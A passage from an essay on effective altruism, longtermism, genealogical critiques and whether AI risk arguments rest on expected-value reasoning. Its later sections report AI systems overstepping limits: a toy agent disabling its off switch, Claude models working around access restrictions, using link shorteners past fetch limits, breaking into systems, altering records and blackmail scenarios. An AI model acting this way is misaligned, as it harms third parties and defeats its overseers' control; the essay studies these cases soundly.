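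They also consider an idea they find in earlier work by Setiya, that people may care more about their contemporaries than about the distant future. They doubt that any plausible version would discount the future enough to matter. For AI safety to rank no higher than bed nets, a future life would have to count 4,000 times less than a present one on their cautious estimate, and forty trillion times less on their main one.

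### What these critics and Crary can say to each other

Pettigrew changes the rule for combining values and probabilities, Thorstad changes the probabilities, and Setiya changes the values. Crary thinks that people who describe a situation in terms of values and probabilities have already lost sight of what matters in it. The first three objections have an advantage in argument because they don't depend on a history of eugenics or the Cold War, and a longtermist can test each one by redoing the calculation. For example, Thorstad can show a longtermist who has never read Foot that an estimate is trillions of times too high.

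Crary could answer that critics who argue in expected-value terms concede too much. If new evidence showed that future centuries would be very safe, Thorstad's objection would lose most of its force, and the claims of people who are owed something now would again look negligible beside 10²⁴ lives. She could also say that the method leads to conclusions like the Quiet End Foundation, which Pettigrew reaches by adjusting one exponent. Readers who are horrified by it don't check whether 1.5 was the right number, because they already know that nobody may decide for everyone else that humanity should end.

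Pettigrew might reply that horror is a reason to look for the faulty premise, and that finding it is useful because the same premise may also affect less horrifying cases. He could add that Crary faces uncertainty too. She warns that better cages may prolong factory farming, but she doesn't know whether they will. An activist who listens to her still has to decide how much certain relief for hens now to give up for a chance of abolition later, and perceiving injustice more clearly doesn't settle that tradeoff.

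The axioms can't settle the disagreement between them, since Crary can reject completeness, or reject continuity where justice is at stake. But she would then need to offer the activist another way to decide. "Pay what you owe first" is a good rule for the employer with unpaid workers, but it is less helpful to a sanctuary manager who owes care to two hundred animals and can afford to feed only a hundred and fifty.

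## What an idea's origin can and cannot show

Pettigrew, Thorstad and Setiya can dispute longtermist calculations without knowing who first made them. Critics who trace expected-value reasoning to capitalism, eugenics or the Cold War offer a genealogy, a history of an idea meant to change how people judge it. They need to explain why the history matters, because sound ideas can have bad origins. For example, scientists in Nazi Germany produced some of the first statistical evidence linking smoking to lung cancer.

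The genetic fallacy is taking an idea's origin as proof that it is true or false. The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term in 1934. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, explains why the point mattered to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Reichenbach lost his post in Berlin in 1933 and fled to Istanbul, where he wrote a book that separates how someone discovered a theory from what justifies it. He apparently wanted to answer the Nazis, who condemned theories, including his, for their Jewish origin.

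### When origin does matter

People sometimes accept a claim only because they trust its source. Queloz's *How Genealogies Can Affect the Space of Reasons* gives the example of Catholic clerics, whose spiritual authority is supposed to come down from the Apostles in an unbroken line. A historian who found a break in the line would damage that authority directly. Some beliefs about AI also rest on trust, so someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% because surveyed experts do should care how the surveyors chose the experts and what the experts stand to gain.

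The same applies when an idea's supporters make claims about its history. If effective altruists present longtermism as the view people reach by extending Singer's concern for distant strangers, then Crary's evidence that transhumanists reached it first counts against that presentation, but not against Greaves and MacAskill's argument, which doesn't depend on who thought of the idea first.

Origin also matters when the process that produced a belief would have produced it whether or not it was true. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes said that if horses could paint, they would paint gods that looked like horses. The gods might still resemble people, but if the Greeks pictured them that way only because the Greeks themselves were people, the picture is no evidence of what the gods look like. This is a debunking argument, which undermines the grounds for a belief without showing that the belief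 is false.

Utilitarians also appeal to the origins of beliefs to cast doubt on them. In *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Cosker-Rowland names Peter Singer and Joshua Greene among those who use such arguments to support utilitarianism. Most people think it is wrong to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. Singer suggests that they recoil because their ancestors could kill only at close range and evolved an aversion to that kind of violence. An effective altruist who distrusts the intuition for this reason can't dismiss every appeal to origins as a fallacy.

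Mogensen and MacAskill (2022), in *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty*, see a difficulty for utilitarians here, because evolution probably shaped people's beliefs about well-being too. Their answer applies something like expected value to moral theories. They consider the view that people who are unsure which theory is right should maximise "expected choiceworthiness", weighting each theory's support for an option by the probability that the theory is correct.

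Suppose a donor assigns utilitarianism a 40% chance of being right and a rival theory 60%. Utilitarianism rates donating 10 units better than not donating, and the rival rates it 10 units worse. The donation scores (0.4 × 10) − (0.6 × 10) = −2, so the donor doesn't make it. Then suppose evolutionary arguments reduce the two probabilities to 20% and 10%, and the donor assigns the other 70% to the view that neither choice is better. The score becomes (0.2 × 10) − (0.1 × 10) = 1, so the donor makes the donation. Utilitarianism has more influence on the decision even though it has become less credible, because its rival lost more credibility. The example assumes that the two theories share a scale, and Mogensen and MacAskill recognise that they may not.

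Srinivasan doubts that debunking arguments can show that people lack knowledge. She imagines a critic telling a feminist that a different education would have given her different views. The feminist answers that she doesn't simply believe what her teachers told her, because she has reflected on women's experiences. The critic can reject this answer only by assuming that her reflections are unreliable, which is what he set out to prove. An effective altruist could give a similar answer to someone who blamed his longtermism on Oxford. Srinivasan adds that the critic's own theory of knowledge is open to the same attack, since people who recently trained in philosophy at Oxford are much more likely to accept it.

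A concept can also carry assumptions that its users no longer notice. In *Debunking Concepts*, Queloz (2023) describes a young woman who comes to suspect that the concept of chastity mainly serves men who want to restrain women's sexual behaviour. She stops using the concept to decide how to live, without concluding that claims about who is chaste are false. *History and the Critique of Social Concepts* also focuses on concepts rather than claims, because many historical arguments against claims commit the genetic fallacy.

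Bostrom's concept of existential risk is a good candidate for this kind of criticism because it has the goal of technological maturity built in. The history of transhumanism helps explain how that goal got into the definition, though a careful reader could find it there without the history. Queloz warns that discrediting one concept does not discredit similar ones. Someone who gives up Bostrom's concept can still worry about human extinction.

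### Histories that vindicate

An idea's history can also give people a reason to keep it. In *The Practical Origins of Ideas*, Queloz describes one method of showing this, called pragmatic genealogy, which uses a partly fictional story about why people might have developed an idea to find out what the idea does for them. One of Queloz's examples comes from Frank Ramsey. An all-knowing being would have no use for probability, but a hiker who is only fairly sure of the path has to decide whether to ask someone. Expressing degrees of confidence lets hikers compare their beliefs. Anyone who has to act without certainty has the same need, and so has a reason to use the concept of probability.

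A favourable origin story has to meet the same standards as a hostile one. Queloz considers an objection by the philosopher Nicholas Smyth, who argues that an idea's original use shows nothing about its present use unless the conditions that made it useful still hold. Honour is an example. Herders without police may have needed a reputation for avenging even small thefts, but people who can call the police don't need one.

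Donors still have to act without certainty, so Ramsey's story supports their use of probabilities in general. It gives less support to the very small probabilities in some longtermist calculations. The hiker soon finds out whether the path was right, while nobody will find out whether a grant lowered the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million.

### A test for the three histories

These cases suggest three questions to ask about any critical history:

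1. Is the history true?
2. Does the inherited feature still do work in today's argument?
3. Would removing that feature change the conclusion?

*Theorizing the Normative Significance of Critical Histories for International Law* (Cueni and Queloz, 2022) mentions that the origins of the contraceptive pill are entangled with the eugenics movement. But a woman who takes the pill today doesn't rely on any belief about which people should have children, so this history gives her no reason to stop.

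Lung tests are different. In the 1850s Samuel Cartwright, a physician who defended slavery, reported that Black people had a lower lung capacity than white people. Manufacturers later built a racial correction into spirometers, the machines that measure breathing, and many doctors were still using it in the 2020s. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended dropping it. Removing the correction changes which patients count as ill. Even this history doesn't prove that the correction is wrong, but it means doctors need a justification that doesn't rely on Cartwright's work.

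Charity comparison does have a capitalist history, in that economists and financiers helped shape it through the QALY and GiveWell's founders. Critics object most to its use of a single scale for very different goods. A donor comparing two malaria programmes hardly needs such a scale, because counting deaths is enough, but a foundation choosing between bed nets and animal sanctuaries could not produce an overall ranking without one. The history therefore draws attention to a feature that matters. Critics still have to show that the scale is a mistake, and Crary's argument for that comes from Foot's theory of the virtues rather than from this history.

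**The eugenic history.** Huxley links transhumanism to eugenics, and transhumanists had a large part in longtermism and a smaller one in effective altruism. If the inherited feature is the ranking of people by intelligence, it mattered in PELTIV, where removing IQ would have changed candidates' scores, but it plays no part in Bostrom's calculation with 10¹⁶ lives, which counts every life equally. Transhumanist beliefs do help to produce his larger figure of 10⁵², but a longtermist who drops them can still use the smaller figure and reach the same recommendation.

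**The Cold War history.** The best-documented route from Cold War analysis runs through health economics to GiveWell's figures for the cost of saving a life, which affect donors' choices. But Bostrom's calculation doesn't depend on anything RAND's analysts added. *Doing EA Better* criticises an assumption that matters more, "military-economic adaptationism", which resembles Cold War thinking whether or not it descends from it. An AI company relies on this assumption when it argues that it must build a dangerous system because a rival otherwise will. Without it, the company would have to consider stopping or pressing for a treaty.

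### Explaining an idea's success

A critical theorist could object that this test is for arguments, while ideology critique is mostly about what ideas do. The philosopher Raymond Geuss set out the aims of critical theories in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981). In a passage quoted in *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013), he writes that they aim at "making agents aware of hidden coercion", so that people can free themselves from it and work out where their true interests lie. He also distinguishes several ways beliefs can be ideological. They may be false, help to maintain unjust power even if they are true, or come from discreditable motives that their holders don't recognise.

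Srinivasan defends explanations of this kind using the historian Samuel Moyn's work on human rights. Moyn traces the rise of human rights language to the 1970s. He suggests that it helped legitimise Western intervention after the end of empire and that, by focusing on whether people have enough, it left room for inequality to grow. The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that Moyn was blaming human rights for the failings of the measures people use to secure them. Srinivasan replies that Moyn is explaining why the language succeeded, by showing how it lets powerful people keep their dominance while appearing to serve justice. That explanation could be true even if people do have human rights.

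Crary can make a similar point about AI companies. Longtermism may have spread partly because it lets executives present the race for AGI as philanthropy, and this could be true even if every step in Greaves and MacAskill's argument were sound. Ratcliffe (2024), in *Genealogy*, complains that writers on the subject confuse debunking an idea with problematising it, or turning something people take for granted into an open question. Someone who learned how useful longtermism is to AI companies could still believe it but want someone other than the companies to decide how fast they may move.

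This answer succeeds if the critic can show how the idea's usefulness helped it spread. Effects can't cause what came before them, so, as Srinivasan notes, either someone promoted the idea for its effects or some process selected it. In effective altruism, the obvious candidate is funding. If donors stop paying people who question large fortunes, ideas that suit the donors will spread even if everyone involved is sincere. *Doing EA Better* was published anonymously out of fear, which fits this explanation, but a record of refused grants would be better evidence.

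Critics go wrong when they treat an explanation of an idea's origin as a refutation of the idea. Gebru came close to this in her tweet about Bengio. People make the same mistake when they argue that the danger of extinction must be imaginary because AI companies profit from talk of it. Companies that sell burglar alarms profit from the fear of burglary, which is a real danger. The young woman in Queloz's example can give up the concept of chastity without losing anything she needs, but a government that stopped thinking about extinction because companies exploit the subject would still face whatever risk there is.

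The Frankfurt School can't rely on this answer as easily as the French philosopher Michel Foucault could. Foucault wanted to know what systems of ideas do, and set aside whether people are justified in believing them. Srinivasan points out that, for the Frankfurt theorists, ideology critique frees people by revealing that their beliefs are defective. *On the Falsity of Prevailing Ideas* finds both a theory of ideology and a critique of ideology in Horkheimer's early work. Crary also makes both kinds of claim, so an explanation of how effective altruism succeeded could support only half of her case.

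### The critics' own origins

The critics' traditions have awkward histories too. Felix Weil, the heir to a grain-trading fortune, paid for the Institute for Social Research, so capitalist money helped found the Frankfurt School. Herbert Marcuse worked for American intelligence during the Second World War and then for the State Department until 1951, after the Cold War had begun. Marie Stopes, who opened Britain's first birth control clinic in 1921, was a eugenicist, but feminists still defend the access to contraception she campaigned for.

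This is all true, but Crary's arguments don't rely on the profits of the grain trade, American foreign policy or a belief that some people are unfit to have children. Cueni and Queloz warn that readers who expect everything they respect to have spotless origins will lose faith in nearly every institution. History would then no longer help them tell better institutions from worse ones.

The theory of ideology does less well on the test. Roberts (2024), in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, traces the idea of false consciousness to radicals such as William Benbow, who wrote in 1832 that no power could keep the people down if they understood their true interests. Since they remained down, Benbow concluded that ignorance and superstition were holding them back. Some ideology critique still assumes that people support an arrangement because they misunderstand it, and its conclusion may change without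 that assumption. If effective altruists understand their own reasons fairly well, a critic has to consider the simpler explanation that the movement succeeded because many people heard the case for bed nets and found it convincing.

Critics might reply that their tradition draws on people who are well placed to see injustice. Srinivasan takes this idea seriously. She argues that when people learn how easily they could have believed something else, they may have to think of themselves as lucky in their history to explain why their beliefs hold up. People born after Darwin are lucky in this way compared with William Paley, who died before Darwin was born and mistook the results of evolution for design. Srinivasan distrusts such claims when powerful people use them to justify dominating others, but gives them more credit when they come from a worker who sees exploitation where an employer sees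 a free exchange. A sanctuary manager who lost a donor could reasonably make such a claim about what the ratings did to her animals. The claim would be much less useful to a philosophy professor in New York or Oxford who wanted to know whether MacAskill's probabilities were right.

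## Do AI risk arguments depend on expected-value reasoning?

Probabilities like MacAskill's appear throughout the literature on AI risk, but not everyone who uses them is reasoning by expected value. People use the same mathematics to decide what to do, to predict how a machine will behave, and to state how likely they think an event is, and only the first use is expected-value reasoning. Someone can estimate the probability that an AI system will escape its operators' control and then decide how to respond without calculating expected value, just as a doctor can tell a patient the odds of surviving an operation and leave the decision to the patient.

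### Rule, model and forecast

Researchers can model a machine as a maximiser without thinking that people should be maximisers. Suppose an AI system scores 100 points for finishing a task, and there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.8 × 100 = 80. If it disables the switch, it loses 5 points but is certain to finish, so it scores 95. A system that picks the option with the higher expected score will disable the switch, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

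Many AI systems learn in a way that resembles this model. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. It tries to maximise an expected sum:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E means the expected value, r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that such a program is in effect a utilitarian that judges every act by its results, with reward in place of pleasure. Old objections to utilitarianism then become engineering faults. If the designers choose the wrong measure of good, the program still pursues it and ignores harm to anything the measure leaves out. Roff suggests that engineers should learn from the constraints philosophers have proposed.

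The comparison is inexact, because a utilitarian counts everyone's pleasure, while the program counts only its own reward. Roff's example of someone who jumps a queue to save time describes an egoist, since a utilitarian would also count the time lost by the people behind. But the worry about what the measure leaves out applies either way, and critics of effective altruism raise a similar one about QALYs.

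A forecast of AI risk is an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. It doesn't measure how bad the catastrophe would be or what anyone should give up to prevent it. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that Toby Ord's 10% risk from AI is the product of two estimates: a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe.

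Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) also distrust forecasts. For *AI going rogue?*, they reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that calculations of probabilities and thresholds were very widespread. They think the figures make speculation look objective and turn authors into "experts". They also think the figures carry an unstated demand, because saying that a measure would reduce the chance of disaster by a given percentage suggests that somebody ought to take it.

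The complaint about false precision is fair. Nobody can check these estimates against a record of past AI catastrophes, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that AI researchers' answers to one survey changed implausibly when the questions were reworded. The complaint about the unstated demand is weaker. Like any forecast, a forecast of extinction gives people a reason to act only if they care about the outcome, and most of the critics also think extinction would be bad.

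Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. In August 2021 forecasters predicted how well AI systems would do on four tests by June 2022, giving ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the best result. The best result fell outside the range on two of the tests. If they had only said that progress would be fast, nobody could have shown how far off they were.

### An argument from the size of the future

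The best-known longtermist argument uses expected value as a rule for action. In outline:

1. The future could contain an enormous number of people, whose lives would on average be good.
2. It is better, other things being equal, if more good lives are lived, so it would be an enormous loss if these people never existed.
3. Some things that people can do now, such as research on AI safety, would slightly lower the risk of an existential catastrophe.
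4. People should do whatever has the highest expected value.

So even a tiny reduction in the risk can outweigh almost anything else people could do with the same money. Bostrom argues this way using a figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, and Greaves and MacAskill give a more careful version that makes exceptions for serious side-constraints.

Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists not to offer this argument to governments, because it implies that governments should do far more than its supporters usually ask for. A government that accepted it could pay scientists large salaries to stop working on technologies that carry even a very small risk. It could build underground colonies whose residents would be permanently cut off from everyone else, ready to rebuild civilisation after a disaster. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut medical care, pensions, parks and sport, and voters would soon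 remove it from office.

They object that a democracy couldn't adopt the conclusion and keep to it, but they don't say that any of the premises is false. They think the interests of people alive now give governments enough reason to act.

### An argument from ordinary stakes

Their alternative uses cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already apply to major regulations. It requires putting a price on reducing the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and the reduction would save one life on average. Economists would call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

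Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For less than $400 billion over ten years, the American government could lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. With fewer than nine billion people in the world, that would lower each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, it would save at least 181,500 lives in expectation.
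3. Each life saved is worth at least $7 million, which makes $1.27 trillion in all.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years, and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.
5. The government should pay for measures whose benefits are greater than their costs.

This argument doesn't count future generations. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and those years are worth about $517 billion, which is still more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions very cautious. With a reduction in risk of half a percentage point, the department's main figure for the value of a life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost.

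The first premise is the weakest. They support it by asking readers to imagine a great many worlds like ours, differing only in the things we are unsure about, and say it seems plausible that the spending would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in a thousand, a reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points. That figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and on the cautious assumptions the programme costs more than its benefits are worth if the true reduction is below about 0.06 percentage points.

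The evidence is better for pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic about that bad seems to come once a century. If prevention lowered the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8%, it would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. There is no such record for AI, but AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion of the total. On the same cautious assumptions, that money would pay for itself if it lowered the risk over the decade by about one in 65,000.

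The charge of technocracy affects this argument, unlike Thorstad's doubts about how long humanity will last or Setiya's defence of neutrality about lives that never begin. American agencies estimate the value of a statistical life mainly from the extra wages employers pay for dangerous work. They therefore count a roofer who takes a dangerous job because no one else is hiring as having shown what the risk is worth to him. The main calculation also gives no weight to people outside the United States, although Shulman and Thornley mention their lives as a further reason to spend the money.

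Shulman and Thornley would also count what citizens are willing to pay to support their moral commitments. The Department of Justice, for example, did this when it assessed rules on access for wheelchair users, noting that the rules would be worth their cost even if other people would pay only pennies, on average, for that access. A critic like Crary would find this a strange defence of a good rule, because if disabled people are owed a way into a courthouse, it doesn't matter how much their neighbours would pay to provide one.

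Shulman and Thornley offer some protection against rule by experts. They want longtermists to promise never to press a government, even in private, to spend more than its citizens are willing to pay. They also object to calculating a measure's cost-effectiveness on longtermist assumptions and then judging the result by a threshold from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a shortcut they find in Matheny's 2007 article on extinction. If governments adopted every proposal that passed such a test, they would spend more than most of their citizens would accept.

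Habermas would probably say that finding out what people would pay is no substitute for letting them discuss what to do. Shulman and Thornley partly meet this objection, because they want longtermists to persuade the public openly. In one survey, 23% of people judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life now. Some of these people may have thought harder, and others may have just followed the prompt. Public discussion would give them a chance to hear opposing arguments.

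This argument also has a closer connection with the Cold War than the longtermist one. Thomas Schelling, whose work on threats still influences studies of nuclear crises, introduced the value of a statistical life in a 1968 essay, "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". The problem had come up at RAND nearly twenty years earlier, when analysts comparing bombers left out the value of the crews' lives and the Air Force objected. Someone who switches from longtermism to ordinary cost-benefit analysis to escape the charge of technocracy is therefore adopting a method with a better-documented military history.

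### An argument about how machines will behave

Many researchers fear AI for a reason that involves neither future generations nor the price of a life. Shulman and Thornley sketch this argument too. It has roughly these steps:

1. Companies are building AI systems that can plan and act on their own, and are trying to make them better than people at most important tasks.
2. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its makers intend.
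3. A capable system with an unintended goal has a reason to stop people from correcting it or switching it off.
4. Companies and governments that are racing one another may use such systems before anyone knows how to control them.
5. The systems could become powerful enough that people can no longer stop them.

If all five are true, people could permanently lose control of AI, and it might kill them. The five claims are about engineering, economics and politics, so a person can accept them while believing that morality is about virtue, rights or the will of God.

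The second premise has some support from simple systems. A program trained not to lose at Tetris paused the game forever. A simulated robot hand learned to use the camera's viewpoint to make human evaluators think it was completing its task. Another program learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of each level, but when researchers moved the coin, the program kept going right. None of these failures did any harm, because people could change the program. But they show that a system can perform well in training without learning what its makers wanted.

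Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann develop this point for modern AI in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They argue that a system rewarded for answers people like may learn to produce answers that only look good. It may also pursue goals it learned in training in situations its makers never considered. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food, though people later invented sweeteners that have the taste without the energy. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent machine's goals would be just as hard to predict from its training, and that almost any such goals would lead to human extinction.

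Joseph Carlsmith is much less certain. In a 2021 report called *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he divided the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and outperform people in important areas | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
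| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in very harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has lost nearly all its power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Both figures are forecasts, not recommendations. Readers can use the breakdown to see exactly where they disagree. For example, someone who thinks safe systems will be fairly easy to build could change the 40% in the third row to 10%, which would lower the result to about 1.3%.

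The third premise is easiest to defend if the machine is a maximiser, like the one that disabled its switch. Thornley has proved that agents whose preferences meet some harmless-looking conditions will often try to control whether people press an off switch. One of his proposals for making agents safer is to train them to have incomplete preferences, so that they have no preference between a longer run and a shorter one. People who say that justice and lives saved don't fall on one scale also give up the completeness axiom.

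Safety researchers fear a machine that never questions its ends, which is close to Horkheimer's worry, as the paper clip story showed. Bareis and colleagues discuss a paper by Leggett that makes the connection explicit by comparing AI beyond human control to the capitalist economy. Leggett says people have already built a corporate machine that can manipulate them, and have given it the single goal of earning a return on capital. The comparison helps explain the fourth premise, because companies that compete for profit have a reason to cut corners on safety.

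### Which premises the criticisms reach

The criticisms apply to different premises of the three arguments.

| Criticism | Size of the future | Ordinary stakes | How machines will behave |
|---|---|---|---|
| A life that never begins is not a loss | Premise 2 | None | None |
| Humanity may not last long enough | Premise 1 | None | None |
| Calculation leaves out what people are owed | Premise 4 | Premises 3 and 5 | None |
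| Experts settle what the public should discuss | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | None |
| Nobody can know the probabilities | Premises 1 and 3 | Premise 1 | Only versions with numbers |
| The ideas come from transhumanism and eugenics | Premise 1, if it counts digital people | None | None |
| The method comes from Cold War analysis | None | Premises 3 and 5 | None |
| Language models won't become agents | Premise 3, for AI safety | Premise 1, in part | Premise 1 |

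The history of transhumanism may even support the argument about machines. Gebru and Torres say this history explains why companies want to build AGI, and the first premise is partly a claim about what those companies are trying to do. A reader can accept all of Gebru and Torres's history and become more worried about losing control of AI.

Bareis and colleagues object instead that this literature treats AI as an independent agent and almost never mentions chips, money, data centres or corporate power. This omission is serious because machines that depend on a few enormous data centres may be easier to switch off, but the companies that own them may refuse to do it. Bareis and colleagues also criticise papers that assume AI will become conscious or sentient. The argument about machines doesn't require this assumption, since a system can disable an off switch without feeling anything.

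Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe two stereotyped camps, one worried about the harm AI does now and the other about losing control of it. They think the camps differ in their values, since the first gives priority to people who bear the greatest burdens, while the second tends to count everyone's interests together. But they also regard the probability of uncontrollable AI as a separate root disagreement. The first camp thinks this probability is negligible for the foreseeable future. If that is right, the argument for worrying about loss of control fails, whatever moral theory its supporters hold.

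### Whether language models can be agents

Crary briefly addresses this factual question in the 2026 talk. She argues that language models seem to speak meaningfully because they are sensitive to how often expressions occur together in their data. Even if they became more accurate, she says, they would need agency to improve themselves and set off explosive technological growth. She defines agency as the ability to step back from an impulse to believe or do something and ask whether one should. She thinks it is unclear why anyone should expect language models to acquire this ability, and calls the belief that it will simply emerge "more religious than scientific".

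Crary criticizes the promise that AGI will soon transform the world, not the fear that AI systems will pursue the wrong goals. For that fear to be justified, a system only has to choose actions that bring about some result and change its approach when something gets in the way, even if it never asks whether the result is worthwhile. A machine that could ask whether it should turn people into paper clips might be less dangerous than one that couldn't.

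There is now a good deal of evidence that language models can act in this more limited sense. Anthropic gives its Claude models tools for browsing websites and running programs. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did things on real websites that nobody had intended. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the server belonged to a university and that, in another case, Claude sent an invented tip to a police department.

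The effects were minimal, but the behaviour is what matters for Crary's claim. In several of these cases, the model got around a restriction to reach a result. Anthropic did not say how many test runs it had reviewed or in what share of them this happened, so we know that models can behave this way but not how often they do.

More serious incidents had come to light during the summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. A model that believes it is in a simulation may not know it is harming anyone, so these cases are weaker evidence of a willingness to do harm. Anthropic then searched about 481 million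 transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Most of those transcripts probably gave Claude no chance to do anything similar, so the search doesn't show how often it would do so if it could.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute shows how often a model exceeded the scope of its task under unusual conditions. The testers asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on models for general release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, about a fifth, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The public was not using the model in this form, but a thief who stole it or a company that left out the safeguards might.

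In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the summer's incidents partly on poor security and partly on two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions "in pursuit of a narrow task". The second fault resembles instrumental reason as Horkheimer described it. The first bears on Crary's definition, because people who engage in motivated reasoning do ask whether they should do something, but let what they want decide the answer. A model that writes out reasons for going ahead is at least outwardly stepping back. Philosophers can dispute whether it is doing anything more, but the harm to the people affected is the same either way.

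These incidents support the first two premises better than the third. A model that breaks a rule to finish a task may have no goal that lasts beyond the task, and no reason to resist its operators afterwards. In a risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that the model probably lacked the kind of dangerous coherent goals that would raise the most serious risks, although it would sometimes misbehave to complete difficult tasks.

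Other research bears more directly on the third premise. Anthropic has published case studies of models that altered records, hid a change to a program or mislabelled a transcript. Some of these models acted against a user's instructions for a purpose of their own, such as protecting another model. Earlier experiments placed models in scenarios where they could resort to blackmail, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in preventing it. This progress counts against the view that nobody can correct these faults, though it offers less reassurance about faults that no one has yet thought to test for.

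Crary's doubts about explosive growth raise the separate question of how fast AI will improve. Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview heavily for programming and generating data, so language models were doing some of the work of AI development, whether or not they could reflect on it. The resulting pace depends on how much each advance speeds up the next, and on how soon researchers run short of chips, electricity or good ideas. Thorstad bases his doubts about an intelligence explosion on limits like these, which a sceptic can cite without any theory of agency.

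The incidents also make it harder to separate present harms from the dangers that worry safety researchers. Crary describes AI safety as concerned only with a "theoretical rogue AGI" and contrasts it with AI ethics, which deals with injuries to real people. A police department that receives an invented tip has a small but real problem because an AI system did something its makers hadn't intended. Gebru and Torres could use the same case to argue that companies shouldn't release general-purpose systems that nobody can test properly.

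### From a warning to a decision

Even a sound argument about machines doesn't tell a government what to do. Suppose a company could release a system with a 99% chance of curing diseases that would otherwise kill 100 million people, and a 1% chance of killing everyone. An expected-value reasoner who counts only the eight billion people now alive would compare the lives saved with the lives lost:

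(0.99 × 100 million) − (0.01 × 8 billion) = 99 million − 80 million = 19 million

The answer is positive, so this person would let the company go ahead. A longtermist would stop it, because 1% of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives is a hundred trillion. Many other people would stop it without doing either calculation, because they think nobody may expose the whole world to a serious risk of death without its consent.

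This last view is much closer to Crary's morality than to MacAskill's. It also gives a campaigner against reckless AI companies a firmer position than a calculation limited to present people, because slightly better cures would make the calculation favour the company even more without weakening the objection about consent. *Views on AI aren't binary* also reports the reply that preventing AI catastrophes is worthwhile whatever one thinks of its first proponents' other beliefs. Someone who rejects those beliefs could still reach the same policy through the objection about consent.

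People who rely on consent still need forecasts. Every flight exposes the people beneath it to some risk without their consent, so a rule against imposing serious risks has to distinguish a one-in-a-hundred chance from a one-in-a-billion chance, even if it never multiplies either by a number of lives. Releasing a superintelligent system would break almost any version of this rule if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the odds, but the rule would not forbid it if the first camp that Bristow and colleagues describe is right.

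Expected-value reasoning is harder to avoid when money is short. A foundation with $10 million can't give all of it to both bed nets and AI safety, and the rule about consent doesn't determine how to divide it. Legislators who forbid a dangerous release face a different choice, because the ban takes almost no money from bed nets. But it may delay a cure, and the patients waiting for it will want to know how strong the evidence of danger is.

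## How these organisations decide, and who has a say

Every year, foundations close to effective altruism decide how to divide far more than $10 million between causes such as bed nets and AI safety. Social scientists have interviewed people who work for these foundations, advise them or receive their funding. The interviews bear on two claims that critics usually make without fieldwork: that effective altruists decide by formula, and that they make decisions for everyone else.

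### Three causes compared

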